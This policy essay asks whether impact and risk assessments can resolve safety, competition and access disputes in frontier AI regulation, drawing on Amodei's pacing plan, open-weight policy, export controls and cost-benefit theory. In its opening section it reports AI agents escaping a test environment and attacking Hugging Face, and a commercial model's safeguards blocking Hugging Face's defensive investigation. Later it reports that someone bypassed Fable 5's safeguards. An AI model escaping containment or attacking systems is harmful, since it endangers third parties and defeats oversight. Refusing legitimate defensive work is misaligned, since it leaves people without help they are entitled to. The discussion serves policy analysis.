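# Whether impact and risk assessments can resolve contested trade-offs in frontier AI regulation

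## The trade-offs in dispute and the procedures meant to settle them

Impact and risk assessments are formal documents that estimate the consequences of a decision before it is made. For frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), governments assess the rules they propose, and developers assess the models they build. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws requiring some of these assessments. Supporters of such laws hope that shared evidence will help settle arguments that companies, officials and critics have so far conducted mostly through essays, open letters and lawsuits.

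Much of the argument concerns the aims of safety, competition and access. Safety means fewer and smaller harms from a model, whether people misuse it or it behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Competition means that firms can enter the market and challenge the ones that lead it. Access concerns who can obtain, run, study or build on a model, and on what terms. Increasing one often reduces another. A demanding safety test may catch a dangerous model, for example, but a small developer may not be able to afford it. Three disputes in 2026 were about trade-offs of this kind.

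### Pacing the frontier

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude developer Anthropic, called on the AI industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which he fears could outrun developers' ability to control the result. The other was a July incident at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight's guide to the plan's legal problems, about 1,200 AI agents escaped their closed environment during a test of hacking skills, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could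 take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek some coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second is harder because competitors who jointly slow down may break antitrust law. Amodei wrote that the US government would need to issue a "narrow waiver".

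The antitrust waiver drew most of the criticism. Andrew Ferguson chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers. He said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers to entry, The Indian Express reported in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Before the essay, when Amodei called in June for mandatory testing of advanced models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that he would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in Anthropic's dominance.

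The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* describes how the plan could enrich the companies that back it. Compliance costs fall hardest on new entrants with little capital. A common pace would let the leading companies cut their heavy spending on training without fear that a more aggressive rival will overtake them. Evaluators would enforce the agreement, much as requiring American railways to publish their freight rates once stopped them from undercutting their own cartel with secret rebates. An understanding with China would restrain the cheapest outside competitors.

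The railway comparison is weaker than it looks, because any agreement to hold back needs inspectors whether the parties want safety or profit. Their presence is therefore not evidence of either motive. The point about spending is harder to answer. Amodei himself says one merit of coordination is that developers could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". However, Anthropic has accepted at least some disadvantage on its own. Amodei said on 30 November that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

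US courts might not weigh these considerations in an antitrust case. Holland & Knight explain that courts first classify the agreement. If its only purpose is to restrict output, it is illegal in itself, and a safety justification is unlikely to save it. If it is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts apply the "rule of reason" and compare its benefits for competition with its harms. A pact to slow development therefore looks much harder to defend than joint safety research in which each company keeps its own timetable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division over an alleged agreement to slow down, and that their complaint rests on the companies' public statements. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies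 had asked both Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption.

Some critics accept much of the diagnosis but object to who would act on it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the company winning that race should help set its rules. Others think pacing is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Better risk estimates might bring Casar and Amodei closer together, but they would do little to answer Karpf's question about who gets to decide.

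### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run and modify it. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came third on a benchmark of real-world work tasks, behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and was much cheaper than they were. Senior US officials then discussed sanctioning Chinese makers of open models, putting them on a trade blacklist, and banning US cloud companies from doing business with them. The officials shelved these ideas for the time being after protests from Silicon Valley, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

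The case for restricting open-weight models is partly commercial and partly about safety. The White House's science adviser accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, which means training its own model on the Anthropic model's outputs. The main safety concern is that developers cannot recall an open-weight model or monitor its use. Amodei takes this seriously, especially in biology, where he thinks a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence would take years. He still opposes a ban. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that banning US businesses from using them would mainly shield US developers from competition, since attackers are rarely legitimate US businesses. He prefers tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and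 compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

On the other side, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, published a letter that two dozen companies and groups signed. *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the signatories' argument that closed models can also fail or suffer breaches in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that open ones let many researchers find and repair weaknesses. A recent incident supports their case. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the platform's staff tried to investigate with a commercial model, but its safeguards blocked the work, so they switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. One incident cannot establish that openness helps defenders more than attackers, and this one concerns hacking, where Amodei's argument about viruses does not apply.

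Both camps have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed ones. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy, suggested that the administration's best move would be to create "regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models, for instance by warning in an official bulletin that they may contain backdoors. He later said this was a prediction, not a recommendation. David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, called such tactics "completely unacceptable", according to News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026). Ball's imagined bulletin is a small risk assessment, and it would scare banks away from the models whether or not anyone had found a backdoor.

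Compulsory tests may be harder for open-weight developers to pass than for closed ones, even if they apply equally to all models. A closed developer can pass by adding safeguards around a dangerous capability. Users of an open-weight model can remove safeguards, so its developer may have to remove the capability itself.

### Who may use the most capable models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not separate users by nationality at short notice and switched both models off for everyone. The department treated access to a model as an export, a legal basis that Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes as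 novel. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Its letter did not address Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the general public.

According to Anthropic, the government was concerned that someone had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5 and could reach hacking abilities that the safeguards should contain. A model that finds unknown software flaws and writes working attacks on them is an obvious security concern, and a government that waits for a full study may act too late. Anthropic disputed both the severity of the problem and the procedure. It said the technique exposed only minor, known flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do much the same (News Ghana, *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models*). It accepted that government should be able to block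 unsafe models, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute (quoted in Gulf News, *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*).

Anthropic also restricts access, and had offered an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of firms because of its hacking abilities. The parties therefore agreed that some people should not have some models, but disagreed about which people, on what evidence, and on whose authority. Such limits mostly disadvantage people outside the trusted group, who take no part in the discussions between a developer and a department.

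### The documents and the people who write them

An impact assessment sets out the expected effects of a proposed rule, project or system before a decision. A regulatory impact analysis is an impact assessment that a government makes of its own proposed rule, usually with an economic analysis of the options. For the June order, it would cover the attacks prevented, the customers cut off, the gain to Anthropic's rivals, and milder alternatives.

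A risk assessment has a narrower scope, covering only what harm could occur, how likely it is, and how severe it would be. It can support the claim that a model is dangerous, but by itself it does not show how much a restriction would reduce competition or access.

A cost-benefit analysis compares options by adding up their gains and losses in money. One option is a compulsory 90-day wait before a developer may use a new model to build its successor, which is at the upper end of what Amodei has suggested. Suppose, with invented figures, that the wait lowers the chance of a $300 billion attack by one percentage point. The expected benefit is 0.01 × $300 billion, or $3 billion, so the wait is worthwhile if its total cost to everyone is less than that. If the true reduction is a tenth of a point, the benefit falls to $300 million. There is no record of past attacks of this kind from which to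 choose between the two estimates. The analyst also counts a dollar lost by a start-up the same as a dollar lost by Anthropic, unless they apply distributional weights, which adjust each gain or loss according to who receives it.

Governments usually assess their own rules and companies their own systems, so the author has an interest in the result. Independent bodies can do the assessment instead or review the author's work. A board of European Commission officials and outside experts reviews the Commission's drafts, and the nonprofit METR evaluates companies' models and investigated the Hugging Face incident. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed in September, calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and oversight by its board. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign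 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will develop the standards among themselves. Outside evaluators may also be only partly independent. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

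These procedures are much older than AI. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to publish a detailed statement of the environmental effects of major projects, and of the alternatives, before going ahead, and there are now five decades of evidence on how well that has worked. Presidents introduced economic analysis of regulation by executive order. In 1978 Jimmy Carter told agencies to analyse the consequences of major rules and the alternatives to them, and in 1981 Ronald Reagan told them to regulate, to the extent the law allowed, only where the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs. In 2002 the European Commission replaced several separate assessments with a single one covering economic, social and environmental effects. Laws on frontier AI have so far been closer to the American environmental statute, which made agencies disclose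 harm, than to Reagan's order, which made them meet a cost-benefit test.

The main assessment duties are these:

- **EU AI Act:** providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them and assess and reduce those risks, a duty in application since August 2025 and enforceable by the Commission since August 2026.
- **California's SB 53:** since January 2026 large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk.
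- **New York's RAISE Act:** the state enacted similar duties in December 2025, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer, points out that the EU's AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before market release, a gap that bears directly on the July incident. Amodei's legislative proposals would close this kind of gap by having companies assess a model before they train it or use it internally. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) puts risk assessment requirements first among five principles for legislation. Critics accuse Amodei, a chief executive, of building a cartel, and he is also a leading advocate of compulsory assessment. That is a reason to examine who gains from the way a law designs assessments, though not an argument against assessment itself.

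### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Anthropic responded to the June order by saying that GPT-5.5 could do much the same. This was a claim about marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it, measured against a chosen baseline. If the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 2% without capable models, 5% with the models already on the market, and 5.5% once a new one joins them, the new model's marginal risk can correctly be given as either 0.5 percentage points, measured against the existing market, or 3.5 points, measured against a world without capable models.

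The concept is useful because a restriction that removes half a point of risk should not get credit for removing five and a half. But when every developer relies on it, each new model may add only a little risk to the last, and these small additions can still raise the total past a level that nobody would have accepted at the start.

Open weights further complicate the choice of baseline. The UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months on cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. A new open model therefore adds little capability compared with the closed models already on sale. But its release can't be undone, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model or monitor its use. The marginal risk could even be negative if defenders gain more than attackers. Huang's side believes this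 is true of hacking, while Amodei doubts it is true of biology. An assessor has to choose a baseline before measuring anything, and that choice can determine the result.

### Four senses of "resolve"

Whether assessments resolve such disputes depends on what counts as resolving one. Four senses need to stay apart.

1. **The assessment determines the answer.** The parties agree beforehand which finding would decide the matter, and the assessment supplies it. Had the Commerce Department and Anthropic agreed that only abilities beyond those of GPT-5.5 justified a ban, a comparative test could have ended the argument.
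2. **It narrows the disagreement.** The parties still want different things, but they drop some claims or accept a smaller range of estimates. Evidence on what testing costs a small developer could do this for the cartel charge, even if it left Karpf's objection untouched.
3. **It makes the decision acceptable to the losers.** They think the outcome wrong and live with it because the procedure heard them and gave reasons. Anthropic's complaint about the June order was partly a complaint that it lacked such a procedure.
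4. **It only moves the dispute into technical choices.** The parties stop arguing about safety against access and start arguing about baselines, probabilities and the money value of a harm, with their original positions intact.

The second and the fourth are easy to confuse because in both cases people who used to argue about aims now argue about numbers. Comparing the decisions each side would accept before and after the assessment distinguishes them. If that range has not changed on either side, the assessment has not narrowed the dispute.

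## Arguments about what an assessment can decide

In *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for cost-benefit analysis as a way to correct predictable mistakes that people and governments make about risk. The more usual argument is economic, that the analysis keeps governments from spending more on a rule than it is worth. Sunstein argues that people rely on rules of thumb, such as judging a danger by how easily an example comes to mind. They also treat one another's fear as evidence of danger, and they focus on one hazard without considering the other effects of regulating it. Often they see a rule's benefits, which are "on screen", but overlook its costs. Officials are less likely to make these mistakes, he argues, if they have to list their options and estimate what each would gain and lose.

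Some costs of the June order on Anthropic's models seem to have been overlooked, since the Commerce Department partly exempted the company's own foreign employees two weeks later. A short list of who would lose access might have shown the problem beforehand, but it would not have settled whether the hacking danger justified the order.

When an estimate is published, those who lose from the decision can also dispute specific figures, produce better ones and, where the law allows it, challenge the reasoning in court. If a comparison of Fable 5 with rival models had been published in June, Anthropic and the department could have argued over the same figures.

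Sunstein adds that people can support cost-benefit analysis for different reasons. An environmental group may want a harm recorded, and a manufacturer may want its costs recorded. Neither has to believe that people's willingness to pay should decide every public question. Critics doubt that the method works so well in government, and Sunstein (2013), in *If Misfearing Is the Problem, Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Solution?*, records their complaints that it produces "paralysis by analysis" or favours well-organised private groups.

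The philosopher Andreas Christiansen (2018), in *On the Cognitive Argument for Cost-Benefit Analysis*, accepts only part of the psychological argument. He agrees that estimating effects corrects false beliefs about the size of a risk and reveals neglected costs. But cost-benefit analysis also puts a money value on each effect. Sunstein defends this step partly because agencies otherwise put very different values on saving a life. Christiansen replies that different values need not be a mistake in reasoning. A government can spend more to prevent one kind of death than another without contradicting itself or treating like cases differently, since one victim may have chosen the risk while another had it imposed on them. If Christiansen is right, the psychological argument supports listing and estimating the effects of a rule, but adding them up needs a separate defence.

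### Three options for open-weight models

A small example shows what the adding up achieves. Suppose a government is choosing between three policies on open-weight models:

- **A:** no limit on releasing them.
- **B:** a compulsory assessment before release.
- **C:** a ban on releasing models above a certain level of capability.

The figures below are invented and in billions of dollars a year. A catastrophe would cost $1,000 billion, and p is its yearly probability under option A.

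| | A: no limit | B: assessment | C: ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access benefits | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Competition benefits | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Compliance costs | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Yearly probability of catastrophe | p | 0.7p | 0.4p |
| Net benefit | 6 − 1,000p | 4.2 − 700p | 0.9 − 400p |
| Net benefit if p = 0.8% | −2 | −1.4 | −2.3 |
| The same, with access counted double | 2 | 1.6 | −1.3 |

A and B are equally good when 6 − 1,000p = 4.2 − 700p, which gives p = 0.6%. The same calculation for B and C gives 1.1%. So A is best if the yearly probability is below 0.6%, B if it is between 0.6% and 1.1%, and C if it is above 1.1%.

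This already helps identify which disagreements affect the choice. If a supporter of A and a supporter of C accept the other figures, they disagree about whether p is below 0.6% or above 1.1%, even if they think they are arguing about whether openness matters more than safety. Two people who put p at 0.2% and 0.4% don't need to settle their difference, because A is best on either estimate. Similarly, if p is 0.8%, the compliance cost of B would have to triple, from 0.3 to 0.9, before A matched it, so nobody needs to settle whether the true cost is 0.3 or 0.5.

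The calculation can't supply p or the weight on access, however. At p = 0.8%, B wins if a dollar of access counts the same as any other dollar, but A wins if it counts more than 1.6 times as much. Someone might choose a higher weight because the people who would lose access are poorer, or out of a belief that open research has a value nobody pays for. Some governments set distributional weights for their analysts, but setting them is a decision about whose gains matter more, and more data on open-weight models would not settle it.

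The example also assumes that assessment works, with Option B cutting the probability of catastrophe by 30%. At p = 0.8%, the cut has to be more than 22.5% for B to beat having no limit. Anyone who doubts that developers' assessments prevent much harm can therefore accept every other number and still prefer A.

### Values without a common scale

In the table, access, competition and catastrophe are all measured in the same unit. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. Someone may love a child, respect a colleague and use a car, but a price is appropriate only for the car. She also doubts that people's choices as consumers reveal what they would support as citizens.

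In *Pricing the Priceless* (2002), the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman raise a similar objection to cost-benefit analysis of environmental rules. They call it "a deeply flawed method" that repeatedly gives biased and misleading results. They object mainly to the price it puts on a life, which analysts usually derive from what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, a sum analysts call the value of a statistical life. Heinzerling and Ackerman argue that the government has in effect set up a market in life and health without the consent of the people whose lives are at stake.

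The dollar value assigned to a death can change which option is best, even when the evidence about AI stays the same. Suppose half of the $1,000 billion in the example stands for 50,000 deaths at $10 million each. An analyst who uses $20 million instead raises the cost of a catastrophe to $1,500 billion. The two switching points then fall to 0.4% and about 0.73%, so at p = 0.8% the best option becomes C, the ban.

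Defenders reply that governments trade lives against money whether or not anyone writes down a price. Choosing A over B at p = 0.8% means accepting an extra 0.24 percentage points of yearly catastrophe risk to save $1.8 billion. The reply is correct and a good reason to publish both figures. It doesn't show that every decision should use the same price, which is Christiansen's point.

The objection is therefore strong against adding the effects into a single total, but weak against listing them. An assessor can leave the effects in their own units and tell ministers that option B improves safety by 0.24 percentage points at a cost of $1.8 billion. Ministers then have to make the comparison themselves and answer for it. They lose a method that ranks the options for them, which was a large part of the appeal.

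### Winners who never pay

Almost every rule makes somebody worse off, so economists who wanted to recommend rules needed a test that didn't require everyone to benefit. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed one in 1939. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, or compensation test, if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay them. One way to apply the test is to add up gains and losses in money.

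Moving from A to B at p = 0.8% passes the test. It reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by $2.4 billion and imposes costs of $1.8 billion: $1 billion from lost access, $0.5 billion from lost competition and $0.3 billion from compliance. The winners could compensate the losers in full and keep $0.6 billion. In practice, a start-up that closes because it can't afford the assessment receives no compensation.

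The test also doesn't show transfers. If B drives $5 billion of business from open-weight developers to companies selling closed models, with no other effect, the total doesn't change, because one side gains what the other loses. Yet critics of AI regulation say the leading companies want this kind of transfer. Using willingness to pay also distorts the result, because it depends on wealth. A university laboratory may need a model more than a bank does and still offer less for it.

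One reply is that taxes and benefits can help people who lose from a rule more cheaply than distorting the rule in their favour. Another is that, over many rules, everyone gains from some and loses from others. Both replies are reasonable when the losses fall on different people at random. They are much less convincing if small developers lose every time, because their losses accumulate and a tax credit can't restore competition that has disappeared.

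Distributional weights would correct for this, but somebody has to choose them. It would be simpler for an assessor to publish who gains and who loses beside the total, which requires no weights, or for a legislature to write compensation into the rule, for instance by paying for small developers' tests with a levy on large ones. In the example, the levy would address the $0.3 billion in compliance costs but not the lost access.

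### When nobody can supply the probability

The discussion so far has treated p as a number someone could estimate. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight described a milder case, in which people can list the outcomes but can't assign them probabilities. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that frontier AI is a harder case, because no one has thought of some of the relevant harms.

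They contrast AI with medicine. Regulators may not know how often a new drug damages the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and what it leads to. It took more than a century to build the vocabulary and reporting systems that make such harms countable, and nobody has built the equivalent for AI.

Carpenter and colleagues use a standard insurance model to show where the difficulty lies. Total losses up to time t are

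X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. The expected yearly loss is the average number of events a year multiplied by the average loss per event. With 0.008 events a year and $1,000 billion per event, this gives the $8 billion in the example's option A. To use even this simple model, an analyst has to know how losses are distributed once an event happens, and that requires some idea of what the event is.

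One proposed remedy is to have one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The groups then repeat the exercise, using the estimates to inform the next round of scenarios. Over time, people imagine events they had not considered before, and some of those events happen. An escape by a large group of AI agents, for example, was only imagined until one occurred in July. The procedure can also calm fears, because a scenario that needs ten unlikely steps looks less likely once someone has written them all down.

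Terrorism insurance is a partial precedent. A US programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. It specified the attack down to the street corner and the wind speed, but did not ask how likely such an attack was. Carpenter and colleagues prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, their procedure gives better estimates than relying on past events alone. Their proof concerns a model, and it is still an open question whether underwriters can put useful probabilities on AI catastrophes.

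Others would drop the language of risk altogether. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that calling something a risk is not meaningful when both the harm and its probability are unknown, and that doing so implies a control over the future that nobody has. She notes that the Australian government favoured a risk-based approach but conceded that this approach might miss unpredictable risks, such as those from frontier models.

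Fry is right that a precise p would be misleading, but a government that refuses to estimate p still ends up with A, B or C, so it needs some way to choose. Suppose experts will say only that p lies between 0.2% and 2%. A cautious government might pick the option with the least bad worst case. At 2% the net benefits are −14 for A, −9.8 for B and −7.1 for C, so it would pick C, the ban. Another government might minimize its largest possible regret, meaning the gap in net benefit between the option it chose and the one that would have been best. That gap is at most 6.9 for A, 2.7 for B and 3.9 for C, so this government would pick B, assessment.

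Neither rule requires a single probability, and both rule out A, which is some progress. But they lead to different choices among the remaining options, and the answer depends on the range. If the experts lower the top of the range from 2% to 1%, the cautious government also picks B. People who used to argue about p will now argue about how far the range extends and how cautious to be, though the question of caution is at least openly about values.

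### Facts for every side

Daniel Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, argues that more research often widens the range of scientifically defensible positions in a political fight. A complex problem has too many relevant facts for anyone to add them all up, so people select the ones that make sense in the light of their values and interests. Each selection can be scientifically sound, and nobody has to be dishonest for the selections to differ. More research gives people more facts to select from, a problem Sarewitz calls an "excess of objectivity".

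He thinks scientific training has a similar effect. Oceanographers once planned to measure ocean warming by sending sound over long distances through the sea, and biologists feared the sound would harm whales. The US National Research Council could neither confirm nor rule out the danger. The oceanographers read its report as permission to go ahead, and the biologists read it as support for their objections.

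The dispute over genetically modified maize in Mexico was similar. In 2001 two Berkeley ecologists reported that engineered genes had spread into native varieties. A crop geneticist judged the work by the standards of his own laboratory and called it worthless. An ecologist who studies how genes spread between plants agreed that half of it was weak, but found the other half well supported and important.

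The argument about open-weight models is similar. Jensen Huang's side may be right about hacking and Dario Amodei's about biology, and a better study of either field would strengthen one side without refuting the other.

Sarewitz uses the US presidential election of 2000 as an example. Florida had to establish a single whole number, the difference between two vote totals. The certified margin was 537 votes, and machines had rejected more than 175,000 ballots as blank or double-marked. An unofficial recount later found that either candidate could have won, depending on which ballots counted as valid. Sarewitz doubts that statisticians, engineers and psychologists would ever have agreed on an answer if they had been given the problem. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days, and the country broadly accepted the result.

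The example supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. The courts could end the dispute because both candidates recognised their authority, and political procedure is no quicker than science when the parties don't accept the procedure. In the fights over frontier AI, who has authority is itself in dispute, as David Karpf's objection to Amodei's plan showed.

Sarewitz also picks disputes that stayed bitter, so his examples leave out questions that research settled quietly. He acknowledges one partial exception, the international agreement to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It helped that scientists had identified a single main cause. But governments were receptive before the main scientific questions had been answered, and the manufacturer DuPont had developed substitutes. The evidence seems to have led to agreement because acting on it was becoming cheaper.

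A climate example in Sarewitz's paper only partly supports his theory. In 2004, satellites and weather balloons appeared to show less warming in the atmosphere than thermometers showed at the surface, and sceptics cited the discrepancy. Sarewitz predicted that resolving it would not end the political argument. In 2006, the US Climate Change Science Program reported that corrected data had removed the discrepancy in the global averages. The political argument continued, as he had predicted, but research had answered a factual question that the sceptics relied on. His theory is better at explaining why assessments fail to end disputes than why they sometimes narrow them. Experiments on whether evidence changes people's minds can test this narrowing more directly.

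Sarewitz proposes a "quiet period" in which politicians settle the conflict of values first. Anyone who made a scientific claim in the public debate would also have to state their values and interests. In *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"*, Lövbrand and Öberg (2005) object that this brings back the separation of facts from values that Sarewitz had just shown to be unworkable. If scientists' values shape which facts they look for, postponing the science doesn't remove the values from it. Lövbrand and Öberg would prefer scientists to examine and explain their own assumptions while they advise. For frontier AI, a quiet period would also be impractical because officials may need test results within days, though requiring people to declare their interests would not cause that delay.

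### Who decides what counts as a risk

The objections so far concern the numbers in the table, but someone also had to choose its rows. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that the planning stage, before any measurement, determines which impacts are considered, which stakeholders are consulted and how much risk is acceptable. They also find no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI that could guide those choices.

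Standard definitions of risk differ. An international guide on safety standards defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, while a widely used general standard defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, and that effect can include opportunities. If a student loses access to an open-weight model, an assessor using the first definition does not need to record the loss. Under the second, the loss matters if it affects the objectives of the organisation doing the assessment, which may be a competitor of the model's developer.

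Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, trace such choices through the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. They were writing about systems that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, and about a draft that legislators later changed. Their main points still apply to assessment in general:

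- **Selecting risks.** A law that concentrates on high risks tolerates the others. The Commission considered rules that would apply whatever the level of risk and rejected them because of their cost, although it had found that they would enforce existing rights more effectively.
- **Measuring them.** A privacy score based on anonymity leaves out people's freedom to shape their own lives. Measures of fairness also conflict. Doctors usually worry more about missing a sick patient, and criminal courts about convicting an innocent person, so no single balance of errors suits both.
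- **Accepting them.** Science can help set a limit for a chemical by finding the dose at which harm begins. It can't find an acceptable rate of discrimination in the same way.

Orwat and colleagues' strongest objection is that the proposal would leave many of these choices to private standards bodies and the companies selling the systems. A court that restricts a right has to weigh that right against a public interest, whereas a company deciding how many errors to tolerate weighs it against its own profit.

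Fry goes further, arguing that risk categories reflect and reproduce existing power structures because the people who define them tend to overlook harms they have never experienced. Her examples include speech recognition that works badly for some accents and an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that returned mostly pictures of Black women. A list of dangerous uses may easily miss such harms. She acknowledges that little evidence existed on how risk-based AI laws work, since governments had barely begun to apply them.

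The claim that defining a risk involves a value judgement is true almost by definition, and no observation could refute it. The separate claim that these judgements systematically favour dominant groups could be false, and the evidence for it is mixed.

Fry cites research on food inspection in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK when all four were subject to the same EU rules. The countries scored risks in very different ways and reached different results. This shows that officials have a lot of discretion in how they interpret "risk", but not that they used it to help large food companies. To show that, a researcher would have to compare the scores with who gained from them.

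Sarewitz's example of genetically modified food fits the claim better. World Trade Organization rules let countries restrict the food only if they have scientific evidence of risk. Many Europeans objected for other reasons, including distrust of multinational companies and worries about the future of their farming. In many countries, most people said they would refuse the food even if it were safe, cheaper and better for the environment. Defining the dispute as one about risk excluded those concerns and favoured exporters.

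The EU's AI Act is evidence against the view that risk categories simply serve dominant groups. It bans systems that cause significant harm by exploiting people's age, disability or poverty. Its high-risk list covers hiring, education, public services and migration, where people with little power have the most to lose. Fry can reply that the list still omits the everyday harms in her examples, but researchers can check whom those omissions hurt.

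Three findings would count heavily against her claim. Developers, officials and members of affected groups might separately rank the same harms in much the same order, in which case it would matter little who defined them. Harms of similar size might receive equally strict treatment whether they fall on weak groups or strong ones. The harms a law left out might prove, some years later, to have fallen no more heavily on disadvantaged people than the harms it covered. For open-weight models, researchers could test the claim more directly by giving two groups of assessors the same evidence, requiring only one group to count lost access and competition, and comparing the rules they recommend.

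## Economic models of safety, competition and access

The comparison of three open-weight policies took the effects of each policy as given, but those effects depend on how companies respond. A developer facing a compulsory assessment might spend more on safety, or it might do the minimum and leave the rest to its customers. An assessor needs a causal model of these responses before putting numbers in the table. Researchers have built several such models for AI since 2025, and their results differ on whether competition makes AI more dangerous.

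### Racing for a prize

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first and winning a very large prize, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would hurt every company, whoever caused it.

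Suppose the same total resources are spread over more companies. Each has more rivals to beat, so it moves a larger share of its budget from safety to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

When enough companies compete, they race to build AGI even though they expect to lose from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safe AGI is worth $100 billion to the company that builds it, and a catastrophe costs every company $200 billion. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, winning is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200, or $40 billion. If more companies join and the risk rises to 40%, winning is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −$20 billion. Every company would now prefer that nobody built AGI, but each stays in the race because dropping out while the others continue would be worse. A company that dropped out would still face the risk of catastrophe and have no chance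 of winning, so it would expect to lose $80 billion.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical number of companies at which winning the race stops being worthwhile. Extra resources per company always speed up the race, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at that number. When there are few companies, extra resources can improve safety by letting each company pursue both speed and safety, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work. A cap on computing power could therefore make an industry with few companies more dangerous.

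The model can't show whether the charge that Anthropic wants a cartel is true. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that companies may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to cut safety. Companies seeking a cartel would support them too. The model also suggests that mergers can sometimes reduce risk, but an assessor would have to weigh that gain against higher prices and narrower access.

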